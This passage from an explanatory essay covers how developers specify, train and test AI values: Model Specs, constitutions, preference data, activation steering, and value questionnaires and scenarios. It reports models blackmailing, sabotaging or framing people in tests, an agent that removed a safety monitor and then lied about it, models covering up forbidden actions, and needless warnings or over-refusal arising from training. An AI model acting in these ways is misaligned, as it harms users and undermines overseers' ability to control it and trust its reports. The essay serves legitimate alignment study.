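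These figures are weaker evidence of what a model learns than they appear. The researchers labelled the replies that judges rejected as well as those they chose, although they took only one of each pair of answers from the OpenAI dataset. If the novelist asks which agents represent historical fiction and both replies try to answer, both may count as information seeking, even if the judges chose between them on accuracy or tone. The audit therefore mainly measures what the conversations were about. Finding out which values the judges rewarded would require comparing the chosen reply with the rejected one in each pair. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the reply that the judges were comparing.

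Because justice makes up a small share of the data, a reward model has fewer examples of it to learn from. It may still have enough, since 3.1% of the Anthropic dataset would be about 10,000 items. Obi and colleagues also found unethical replies among those that judges had chosen. This is a more direct problem, because training makes such replies more likely.

A preference model can also be unreliable in situations unlike those it learned from. Kutasov and colleagues tried to select examples of AI agents behaving well under temptation, using the preference model that Anthropic used in training. This method worked worse than asking a language model to remove the examples in which the agent gave in. They think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in that setting.

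### Schwartz's values as a training target

Value FULCRA, a 2023 dataset of language models' outputs scored on Schwartz's dimensions, offered a more direct way to train on values. The accompanying method, BaseAlign, trained a model towards a target profile on the same dimensions.

The idea is easiest to see as geometry. Each reply is a point whose coordinates are its scores *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>10</sub>, and the target is another point, *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>10</sub>. A simple reward is the distance between them with a minus sign in front:

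reward = −√[(*v*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (*v*<sub>10</sub> − *t*<sub>10</sub>)²]

Scoring a bad reply separately on each of ten values shows which ones it conflicts with, whereas an ordinary reward model gives it only a low score. A developer could also change the target for a different population without collecting new comparisons.

However, a profile describes someone's priorities across many situations, and a single reply rarely expresses more than one or two values. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and the target is 1 for benevolence, 1 for security and −1 for power, ignoring the other seven values. Someone asks how many miles there are in ten kilometres. The correct answer involves none of these values, so it scores 0 on each, and its distance from the target is √3, or about 1.73. If the model adds a warning about driving at night and scores 1 for benevolence and security,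 the distance falls to 1. A model trained only to minimise this distance would learn to add such warnings to factual answers, unless its designers exempted questions to which the values don't apply.

Schwartz's list also seems poorly suited to describing how an AI system behaves. Obi and colleagues made their own list, and its two largest categories, which cover two-thirds of the items they labelled, have no obvious place among his ten values. In his survey, curiosity counts towards self-direction and wisdom towards universalism, but a reply that names three literary agents expresses neither very clearly. Because his values reflect human needs, hedonism and stimulation help describe how a person wants to live but are of very little use for describing how a chatbot answers questions.

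The list also lacks distinctions that developers need, such as between honesty and helpfulness. None of the ten values covers accepting correction from the people in charge of a system, though conformity comes close. Schwartz's values seem better suited to describing the people an assistant serves. It would help the assistant to know whether the novelist cares more about success or the pleasure of writing, because he might be happier printing 30 copies for his family.

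### Changing activations

While a language model reads and writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To make the assistant franker, researchers can collect the activations that accompany many frank reviews and those that accompany many flattering ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, *d*, is a direction from flattery to frankness. They then add some of it at one layer as the model writes:

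new activations = old activations + *α* × *d*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and at zero the model behaves as before. This is the closest a language model comes to the care robot's adjustable weight, but it is less certain to change only the value it is named for. If the frank reviews in the sample were also unkind, *d* will include unkindness, and the novelist will get feedback that is unkind as well as frank. A small *α* may do nothing, while a very large one can make the text incoherent. The push also applies to everything the model writes, so a setting that suits book reviews could be disastrous in a letter of condolence.

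### The documents that developers write

For each of these routes, somebody has to decide what counts as honest. The main developers now publish long documents that set this out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company has written its own since 2024. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The contributors write mainly for human readers, and usually describe behaviour they expect the models to achieve within three months.

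The core of the Model Spec is a "chain of command", which gives each instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can override the defaults but not the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build a bomb. The assistant can adjust its default tone to the mood of a conversation, but it can depart from the default of truthfulness only when explicitly instructed. If the novelist sounds fragile, it can soften its wording but not its verdict. If he asks it to play his biggest fan, it can give exaggerated praise. The chain of command resembles the care robot's strict priority rule, but it ranks sources of instructions rather than values.

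On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what each value means.

| Value | What OpenAI means by it |
|---|---|
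| Faithfulness to human intent | Understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respecting firm safety limits and considering foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Care | Attending to the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work |

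OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. In Gabriel's terms, the target lies somewhere between a person's intentions and their informed preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, but should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has already made. So the assistant can tell the novelist that he may get only one chance with each agent, but it should help him write the letter if he still wants to send the book.

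OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Some of it described practices that models no longer needed to be told about, such as showing their working before answering hard calculations, which they now learn through reinforcement learning. But Mowshowitz reports that the cuts included instructions to love humanity and to be curious, and objects that these were never matters of style. He has a point, since both sound more like values than practices. He also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model anything about hard cases. This is a serious fault if OpenAI wants the document to guide judgement in cases the rules don't cover.

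Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action, and thinks the October changes made the two approaches more different. Anthropic hires people for this work. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec".

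Both companies wrote their documents on their own authority. OpenAI says that it writes the Spec, sets the limits and trains the models, while developers and users direct the models within those limits. It doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as they see fit, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to leave users plenty of freedom, but OpenAI still adjudicates morality when it sets the hard rules and the model's default behaviour. One of the three goals at the start of the March version was to protect OpenAI's licence to operate, and the public might have given that goal a lower priority. Both companies have asked for public input, but they decide how to use it.

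Still, a published document is much better than a secret one. If the assistant flatters the novelist, he can look up whether OpenAI intended that. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear, so the flattery is a fault he can complain about. OpenAI also argues convincingly that more intelligent models will still need such documents, since intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make.

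Readers may mistake the document for proof of how the models behave. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its constitutional training made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated this claim. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the October update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

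OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training takes time to catch up with new text, can teach the wrong thing by accident, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

Kutasov and colleagues studied that last problem using the blackmail test and two similar tests, in which the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time on average.

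They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, each with a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. The rate fell only to 15%, although every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation nearly the same as the tests.

The researchers next changed how the assistant explained itself. They generated the transcripts with added instructions to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. The assistant had also resisted temptation in the earlier transcripts, but often without discussing it. In the new transcripts it talked through its ethical obligations, and after training on them the rate fell to 3%.

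In the last dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. The assistant had no tools, no goal of its own and nothing to gain.

| Training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Wrong action in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
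| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The paper's introduction rounds the last figure down to zero. Some datasets differ in size, so the researchers repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each and got similar results.

The model trained on advice also did better overall on an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour than the models trained on temptation scenarios, including the one with 28 times as much data. Anthropic trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on temptation scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison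 is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it is consistent with the experimental results.

The advice worked almost entirely because of the quality of the replies. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dilemmas and the first replies, then reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. When the researchers left out this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so practice in talking about ethical dilemmas achieves very little by itself.

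Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The experiments support this, but they don't fully isolate the effect of reasons. Rewriting a reply to fit the constitution can improve the advice as well as the explanation. The instructions in the earlier experiment also told the assistant what to value, besides prompting it to reason. A cleaner test would keep the advice identical and delete only the explanations.

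Sonnet 4, the model that wrote the improved replies, was the same one that misbehaved 22% of the time. It could already give the right reasons when it had the constitution to consult and was working on someone else's problem. Training on the improved replies seems to have taught it to apply reasons it could already give.

The researchers also tried teaching the constitution itself. Before a model's chat training, they trained it on documents that another model had written about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% isn't comparable with the 22% above because the starting model was different. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than the same material in question-and-answer form. The researchers suggest that models absorb facts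 from documents during their early training and mostly learn how to use them from chats.

Models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that these models had partly internalised it. But those models had often been trained on more of the documents, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. More reassuringly, the gains lasted when the researchers put a smaller model through reinforcement learning afterwards. Adding more varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to the safety training also made the model improve faster on the temptation tests.

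### Learning a value or only its practices

Seven months later, another group at Anthropic, the interpretability team, published a more pessimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey says the team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned towards present-day safety work partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

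The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on cases that resembled the test, but some of their other training carried over, at least to the situations they measured. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement in a planning document and has no experiment behind it, but it draws on failures that no one had thought to test for. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so some of the recent failures probably occurred in models that had been taught reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say these methods are only part of a solution and won't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

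A value guides judgement across many situations, so a model that has learned a value, and not just its practices, should apply it in new ones. An assistant that criticises dull novels but falsely denies having deleted a file has learned how reviewers behave but hasn't learned honesty. By this standard, the model that resisted blackmail only in familiar scenarios had learned a practice. The model trained on advice had learned something broader, because advising a user and acting under temptation have little in common except the reasons for doing the right thing.

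Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. Together with the effect of changing the AI's name, this suggests that the models had not fully learned the value, and that what they learned was partly tied to a character called Claude and could weaken when a prompt led them away from it. A person who is kind at home and ruthless at work is also inconsistent, but affects fewer people than a widely used model, which repeats the same inconsistency in every conversation that triggers it.

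The practical lesson for developers is to keep training examples well away from the test. If a company trains its assistant on thousands of honest book reviews and then tests it on book reviews, a perfect score won't show whether the assistant has learned honesty, and will hide the problem if it hasn't. This is why Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky. They got the best results by combining good examples with the principles behind them.

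Even then, a good explanation doesn't prove that the model acted on it. In these experiments, "reasoning" meant the explanation the model wrote for the user, and the researchers had switched off the longer private reasoning Claude can do before answering. A model could learn to write admirable explanations as another learned behaviour, without acting on the reasons they give. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what a model writes may reveal less and less about why it acts. This is one reason the team wants to monitor activations directly.

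## How a system's values are tested

A company that has trained its writing assistant to be honest can test its honesty by asking the model how much honesty matters to it, seeing what it chooses in invented situations, or studying what it tells real users about their drafts.

| Test | What the tester does | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Gives the model a scale written for people | How the model describes itself | Whether it acts that way |
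| Scenarios | Has the model choose between actions that stand for different values | What it picks from a short list | What it would do without the list |
| Real use | Has software label the values in actual conversations | What the model's replies express | Whether the replies are true |

An assistant might rate honesty as extremely important, pick the honest option in every test scenario, and still tell a retired man that his dull novel is wonderful.

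### Questionnaires

If a model's values were organised like those of people, its answers to Schwartz's questionnaire should reproduce his circle. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57-item portrait questionnaire to six models, 300 times under each of several sets of instructions. They mapped the correlations between the 19 values and measured how far each map lay from one based on Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data. A distance of 0 in the table would be a perfect match. Under the plain instructions, the sixth model's answers (Gemma 2 27B) varied too little to map.

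| Model | Plain instructions | Persona the model invented | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

With plain instructions, the models did not reproduce the circle. This counts against them less than it might seem, because the circle describes how people differ from one another. Running one model 300 times is more like having one person fill in the form 300 times, so most of the variation between runs may be noise.

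A value anchor tells the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, for example someone who obeys all rules and laws. The models then gave high scores to that value and its neighbours and low scores to values on the opposite side of the circle, roughly following a cosine curve. This scoring pattern almost guarantees that the correlations between values will also form a circle. If a model scores each value by the cosine of its angle from the anchor, and the anchors are evenly spaced, the correlation between any two values equals the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours among 19 values are about 19 degrees apart, so they correlate at 0.95, and values at right angles correlate at 0.

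The models have therefore learned which values tend to go together in people. That is useful in an assistant that has to infer what a user cares about, but it doesn't show that the models hold any of these values themselves. The anchors only partly explain the result, since GPT-4 did nearly as well with personas it had generated.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the 40-item version to ten later models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5. The models mostly ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest, and power, achievement and tradition lowest. Across five rewordings of the instructions, a model's scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average. A Chinese translation made little difference, and each model's English and Chinese profiles correlated at 0.95 or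 higher.

A stable profile can still come from a habit of answering rather than a value. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two with personality questionnaires that include reversed items. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, for example, and "I keep my cool" counts against it. If *F* is a respondent's average on the forward items, *R* the average on the reversed ones, and 3 the middle of the scale, then

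trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) ÷ 2

response bias = (*F* + *R*) ÷ 2 − 3

Someone who averages 4 on the worried items and 2 on the calm ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Across 56 models, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of those between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. The bias was weaker in proprietary models but still present.

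Schwartz's portraits have no reversed items, so these formulas don't apply to them directly, but centring the ratings also removes any constant tendency to answer high or low. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a centred score of 0 for every value, which is correct because its answers reveal no priorities. Without centring, a tester could report that the model cares deeply about every value.

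Other details of presentation can also change a model's answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open models (at most 14 billion parameters) under different personas. In most of the models, changing the task instruction or the symbols for the answer options changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. The effect may be smaller in the leading models, but a tester has to measure it to know.

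### A longer list of values

Schwartz's ten values leave out much of what people want from software. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024) extended his list. Thirteen researchers coded 411 papers on alignment and matched the values they found to his ten. They collected 69 example values and added a group called "Desired Values for AI Tools", which covers usability (accessibility, customisation and economy) and human-likeness (transparency, autonomy and awareness).

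With the additions, testers can name qualities that the original list handles badly, such as whether an assistant adapts to its user. Some of the grouping is questionable. The list treats transparency as an example of human-likeness, though people can rarely explain exactly how they reached a decision, and it puts politeness and morality together under conformity. The list also records what alignment researchers have studied, which isn't necessarily what users need. Shen and colleagues did mark the gaps, noting that no paper in their collection examined loyalty or protecting the environment.

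In *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) introduced ValueCompass, a test covering 49 values. They asked 72 people which values AI should uphold in four scenarios: collaborative writing, education, public services and healthcare. Five language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral, answered the same questions under eight personas.

People most often agreed that AI should be prudent, truthful and honest. The models favoured customisation, politeness and protecting the environment. They also agreed that AI should uphold "Choose Own Goals" and "Meaning in Life", which people largely rejected. Shen and colleagues see this as a worrying sign that models might act autonomously and escape human control.

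The wording allows a more innocent interpretation, because an AI tutor could uphold "Choose Own Goals" by letting pupils set their own goals or by setting its own and ignoring theirs. The care robot raised the same problem, since serving a resident's self-direction is different from having self-direction as a motive. A tester could separate the two interpretations by asking whether the AI should let people choose their own goals, or by giving the model a task in which it could substitute its own goal for the user's. The people's answers are also weak evidence about any one scenario, because the 144 completed forms covered four scenarios, an average of 36 each. The models tested were from 2024, so the ratings don't describe current ones.

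### Choices in scenarios

ValueCompass sets its questions in scenarios but still asks for opinions. *Knowing But Not Doing* compared the ten models' questionnaire answers with their choices. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write actions that expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. They arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each, and also gave a selection of the questions to people. A model's score for a value was how often it picked the actions written for that value.

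The correlation between the questionnaire profile and the profile of choices was only 0.32 in models and 0.41 in the 47 people who passed attention checks. The researchers call this a "knowledge–action gap". A correlation across ten values is very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79), so the difference between the two figures is no reason to think the gap is wider in models than in people.

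Another result casts doubt on what the choices measure. The choice profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, and the models' average correlated 0.99 with the human average. One scenario suggests why. A separated mother is upset that her former partner didn't consult her before planning to take their three-year-old to meet his new girlfriend. She can use her position as a parent to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what they agreed, concentrate on the fun her son will have, or remind her former partner of the family's traditions. Most sensible advisers would probably suggest the meeting, even if they care deeply about tradition.

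If respondents simply pick the best advice, the scores mostly reflect which values GPT-4o and Qwen happened to write good advice for. That would make all the models look alike, and would weaken the correlation with the questionnaire even for a model that always acted on its values. The researchers could test this by having people rate the quality of each action without seeing its value, then comparing only actions of similar quality.

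*Knowing But Not Doing* rules out one explanation of the gap, that the models can't recognise which action matches a value. When the researchers told four of them which value to look for, they picked the matching action 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held the value, and Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of asking models about the same situations. The study tested 35 configurations of open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on 5,144 situations. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer. Each also completed Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. The table gives the median rank correlation between the value profiles from each pair of methods.

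| Methods compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

The more similar two methods were, the more closely their results matched. A model's rating of a particular response predicted fairly well whether it would choose that response, but its answers to the general questionnaire barely predicted what it would write. However, only 14 to 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for these comparisons, and the free-text profiles did not meet the researchers' standard for coverage.

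Option order also affected choices in all 18 configurations that had enough data to test it. The model with the strongest order bias chose option A about 66% of the time. If a tester always put the honest action first, a model with that bias and no preference for honest actions would still choose the honest one about two-thirds of the time. Repeating the question in the same order wouldn't help, because the bias would be the same each time. The tester has to present the options in both orders and count only the cases where the model chooses the same action both times.

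*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on decisions that contrast traditional with secular values, and survival with self-expression. Changing the topic or the model's role could move scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. A company could responsibly use such a test to say that one model leans more secular than another, but not that a model is "70% secular", because a different mix of questions would give a different figure. Most testers don't provide the evidence for even the first claim. Of the 14 earlier instruments that *GYROval* reviewed, only three reported any statistic on whether their results were repeatable.

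### Values in real conversations

Scenarios contain only the conflicts a tester thinks of. In *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic instead studied the values Claude expressed to its users. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. Another copy of Claude then read each conversation and listed the values in it. The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence the reply, whether Claude stated it or only implied it.

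The software found 3,307 different values. The five most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least from task to task. Other values depended heavily on the request. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of conversations, mostly when the user wanted harmful or unethical content.

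To find these links, the researchers compared how often a value occurred in a task with how often it would occur by chance. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 conversations are about relationships and 1,000 mention healthy boundaries. Chance would put 20 in both groups. If *O* is the observed number, *E* the expected number, and *p* and *q* the shares of conversations with the value and the task, the score is

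(*O* − *E*) ÷ √[*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

With 200 conversations in both groups, the score is about 41, far above the paper's threshold of 4.33. But if the task were ten times rarer and the value still ten times as common as expected, the score would be only about 13. A high score means a link is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also use the score to judge which of two links is stronger, but it is a poor guide to that.

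Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values in 98.8% of the conversations they checked, which suggests the labels are accurate. But the results still depend on what the software is asked. It found user values in 45% of conversations when asked to list those that users stated explicitly, and in 64% when asked to classify how Claude responded to users' values.

A larger limitation is that the labels describe only what a reply expresses. If the assistant falsely tells the novelist, "I'll be completely frank, this is ready for publication", the software may well record honesty, and somebody would have to read the novel to detect the lie. To protect users' privacy, the method also drops values that appear in only one or a few conversations, so it could miss the rare failures that a developer most needs to find. It did find some uncommon, undesirable values, such as dominance and amorality,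 which led the researchers to possible cases of users getting around Claude's safeguards.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* applied a similar method to 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three newer models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). The researchers merged the values into 339 and looked for those that occurred together, which produced four scales: from deference to caution, from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour to execution. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

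Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet about 61% of the time. A user might not notice this difference in a single chat. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so two people who ask about the same business plan in different languages could come away with different ideas of how good it is. Anthropic doesn't know how much of this variation suits the conventions of each language and how much is an accident of training.

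The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in the labels, so a model could change a lot without its score changing on any of them. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* also points out that Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling, so a Claude model was again judging Claude models. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and on 800 translated conversations, but could not rule out some bias between languages.

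### When a model says one thing and does another

Questionnaires and real conversations seem to give different results for achievement. The ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* ranked it near the bottom, but the ten values Claude expressed most often include efficiency and accuracy, which Shen and colleagues class as achievement. The results may still be consistent, because a person who values achievement wants to succeed, while an assistant that checks a user's figures is helping someone else succeed. In that case, the error would be in how the list maps values to actions.

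Such mappings from text to values are less reliable than they look. *Value Portrait* (2025) links a response to the values of people who say it resembles their own thinking. Chetvergov and colleagues compared these links with the values that five kinds of software detected in the same texts, and the median correlation was close to zero. For example, people who value security may identify with a reply that never mentions safety. Both methods are reasonable, but the same behaviour could pass a test based on one and fail a test based on the other.

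If the writing assistant gives honesty the highest rating but still praises the dull novel, the company can find out what went wrong by asking a few more questions.

| What the company finds | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The rating drops when the company rewords the question or reverses the scale | The test |
| Independent readers don't think the praise is dishonest | The mapping from honesty to this reply |
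| The model also praises the novel when a publisher asks about it | The model's literary judgement |
| The rating is stable, readers call the praise dishonest, and the model tells the publisher that the book is dull | The model's honesty |

Even the last finding has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to talk about honesty without acting on it, or it may value honesty but put kindness first. The company would have to test cases where the two values conflict, since a high rating for honesty alone doesn't show what the model will give up for it.

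Many studies compare a model's stated values with its actions but don't go on to do this kind of check. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps in six models, and the gaps varied by value, culture and topic. This variation is a reason not to quote a single overall figure for a model, but it doesn't show what causes the gaps.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves fail to match their behaviour because psychologists' questions use concepts that don't fit machines. He wrote 300 items about things language models actually do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered consistently, and their answers grouped into five clear traits. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate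 a sample of them for the same traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its behaviour was 0.09. Wordiness was the only trait that showed much agreement, with a correlation of 0.40.

For caution, the correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was slightly negative, even though caution was the trait people rated most reliably of the five. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Borrowed vocabulary therefore can't be the whole problem. With only 25 models and 20 requests, the study is too small to rule out a modest relationship for any single trait, but its results are strong evidence against relying on a model's self-description instead of observing what it does.

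Asking a model to reason about its values before it replies may not do much to make the reply match them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models in 4,941 scenarios, having them state their values, reason about the situation and then write dialogue. A gap remained between the stated values and the dialogue. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue closed this gap more reliably than correcting the reasoning did. This suggests that at least some of the problem lies in how models turn principles into replies.

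### What would make a test valid

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) distinguishes a test's reliability, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated, from its validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. For example, a test of flattery shouldn't just measure politeness. Contreras's questionnaire was highly reliable but failed to predict behaviour.

Psychologists trust Schwartz's questionnaires partly because people's scores are related, if modestly, to how they live. A language model doesn't live a human life, so its rating of "It is important to her to have a good time" may reflect what a helpful assistant would be expected to say rather than anything like a person's liking for pleasure. Schwartz's questionnaires and theory are also public, so a model may have been trained on descriptions of the pattern that the tester hopes to find. *Values in the Wild* argues that we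 are unlikely to learn anything meaningful about a model from its hedonism score.

A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

answer = *a* + *b* × strength of the value + error

Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* is 1 for people, so a person whose value has strength 2 answers 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 0 for a model, it answers 5 whatever it values. The two scores are comparable only if *a* and *b* are the same for people and the model. This is scalar invariance, which researchers could not establish even between some countries. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers cannot interpret a model's score as they would a person's without checking for invariance.

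A model that fails this check may still have values. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that standard questionnaires gave inconsistent patterns in models, while a method by Ye and colleagues that extracts values from free text largely reproduced Schwartz's circle. The questionnaire may therefore be the wrong instrument. But models learn from human writing, so their text could contain the human pattern even if nothing similar guides their decisions.

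A test also needs to predict behaviour that its designers didn't use to build it, and people should judge at least some of that behaviour. In Contreras's study, the models' questionnaire answers about their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who used only AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

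The most convincing evidence would come from changing a model and checking whether the test detects the change. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, for instance, produced versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved at very different rates. A good test of ethical values should rank those versions correctly without using scenarios like those in the experiments. Scores for unrelated qualities, such as wordiness, should stay roughly the same. If all the versions' self-reports showed equal concern for ethics, the company would know not to rely on its writing assistant's self-reports about honesty.

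## How values and rules are revised after deployment

Suppose a care home tests its robot thoroughly in January and finds that it treats the residents as they wish. A year later the software is the same, but a third of the residents are new, a pandemic has begun and ended, and the managers have made a rule about masks. The January results were accurate, but they don't describe the home as it is now.

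McKinlay and colleagues sort such changes by how quickly they happen. The context can change between one decision and the next, and a system's stakeholders change over its working life. A society's values usually take years or decades to change, as attitudes to duelling did. Tzeng and Dignum cite growing concern for sustainability as a more current example.

| What changes | Example in the care home | Suitable response |
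|---|---|---|
| Context | The robot discusses a resident's medicine in her bedroom, then follows her into the lounge, where her neighbours can hear | Staff tell the robot which settings are private and what it may discuss in each |
| Stakeholders | A resident who used to enjoy the robot's company now wants quiet | Staff ask the residents again at regular intervals |
| Society's values | Families start to object to how much energy the home's automated systems use | The home never depends on a system so heavily that it can't replace it |

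The last response is harder than it sounds because, as McKinlay and colleagues point out, many organisations still run outdated systems. They leave open how often staff should ask people about their values, since each round takes up their time and intrudes on their privacy.

Another difficulty with asking again is that people's answers vary even when their values don't. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 participants they analysed completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up repeatedly. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time, and more often when it involved many trade-offs.

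Suppose the home asks 100 residents the same yes-or-no question twice, and each answer has a 10% chance of being the opposite of the resident's settled view. About 18 residents will give different answers the second time (100 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even though nobody has changed their mind. A manager who updated the robot after every survey would mostly be responding to random errors.

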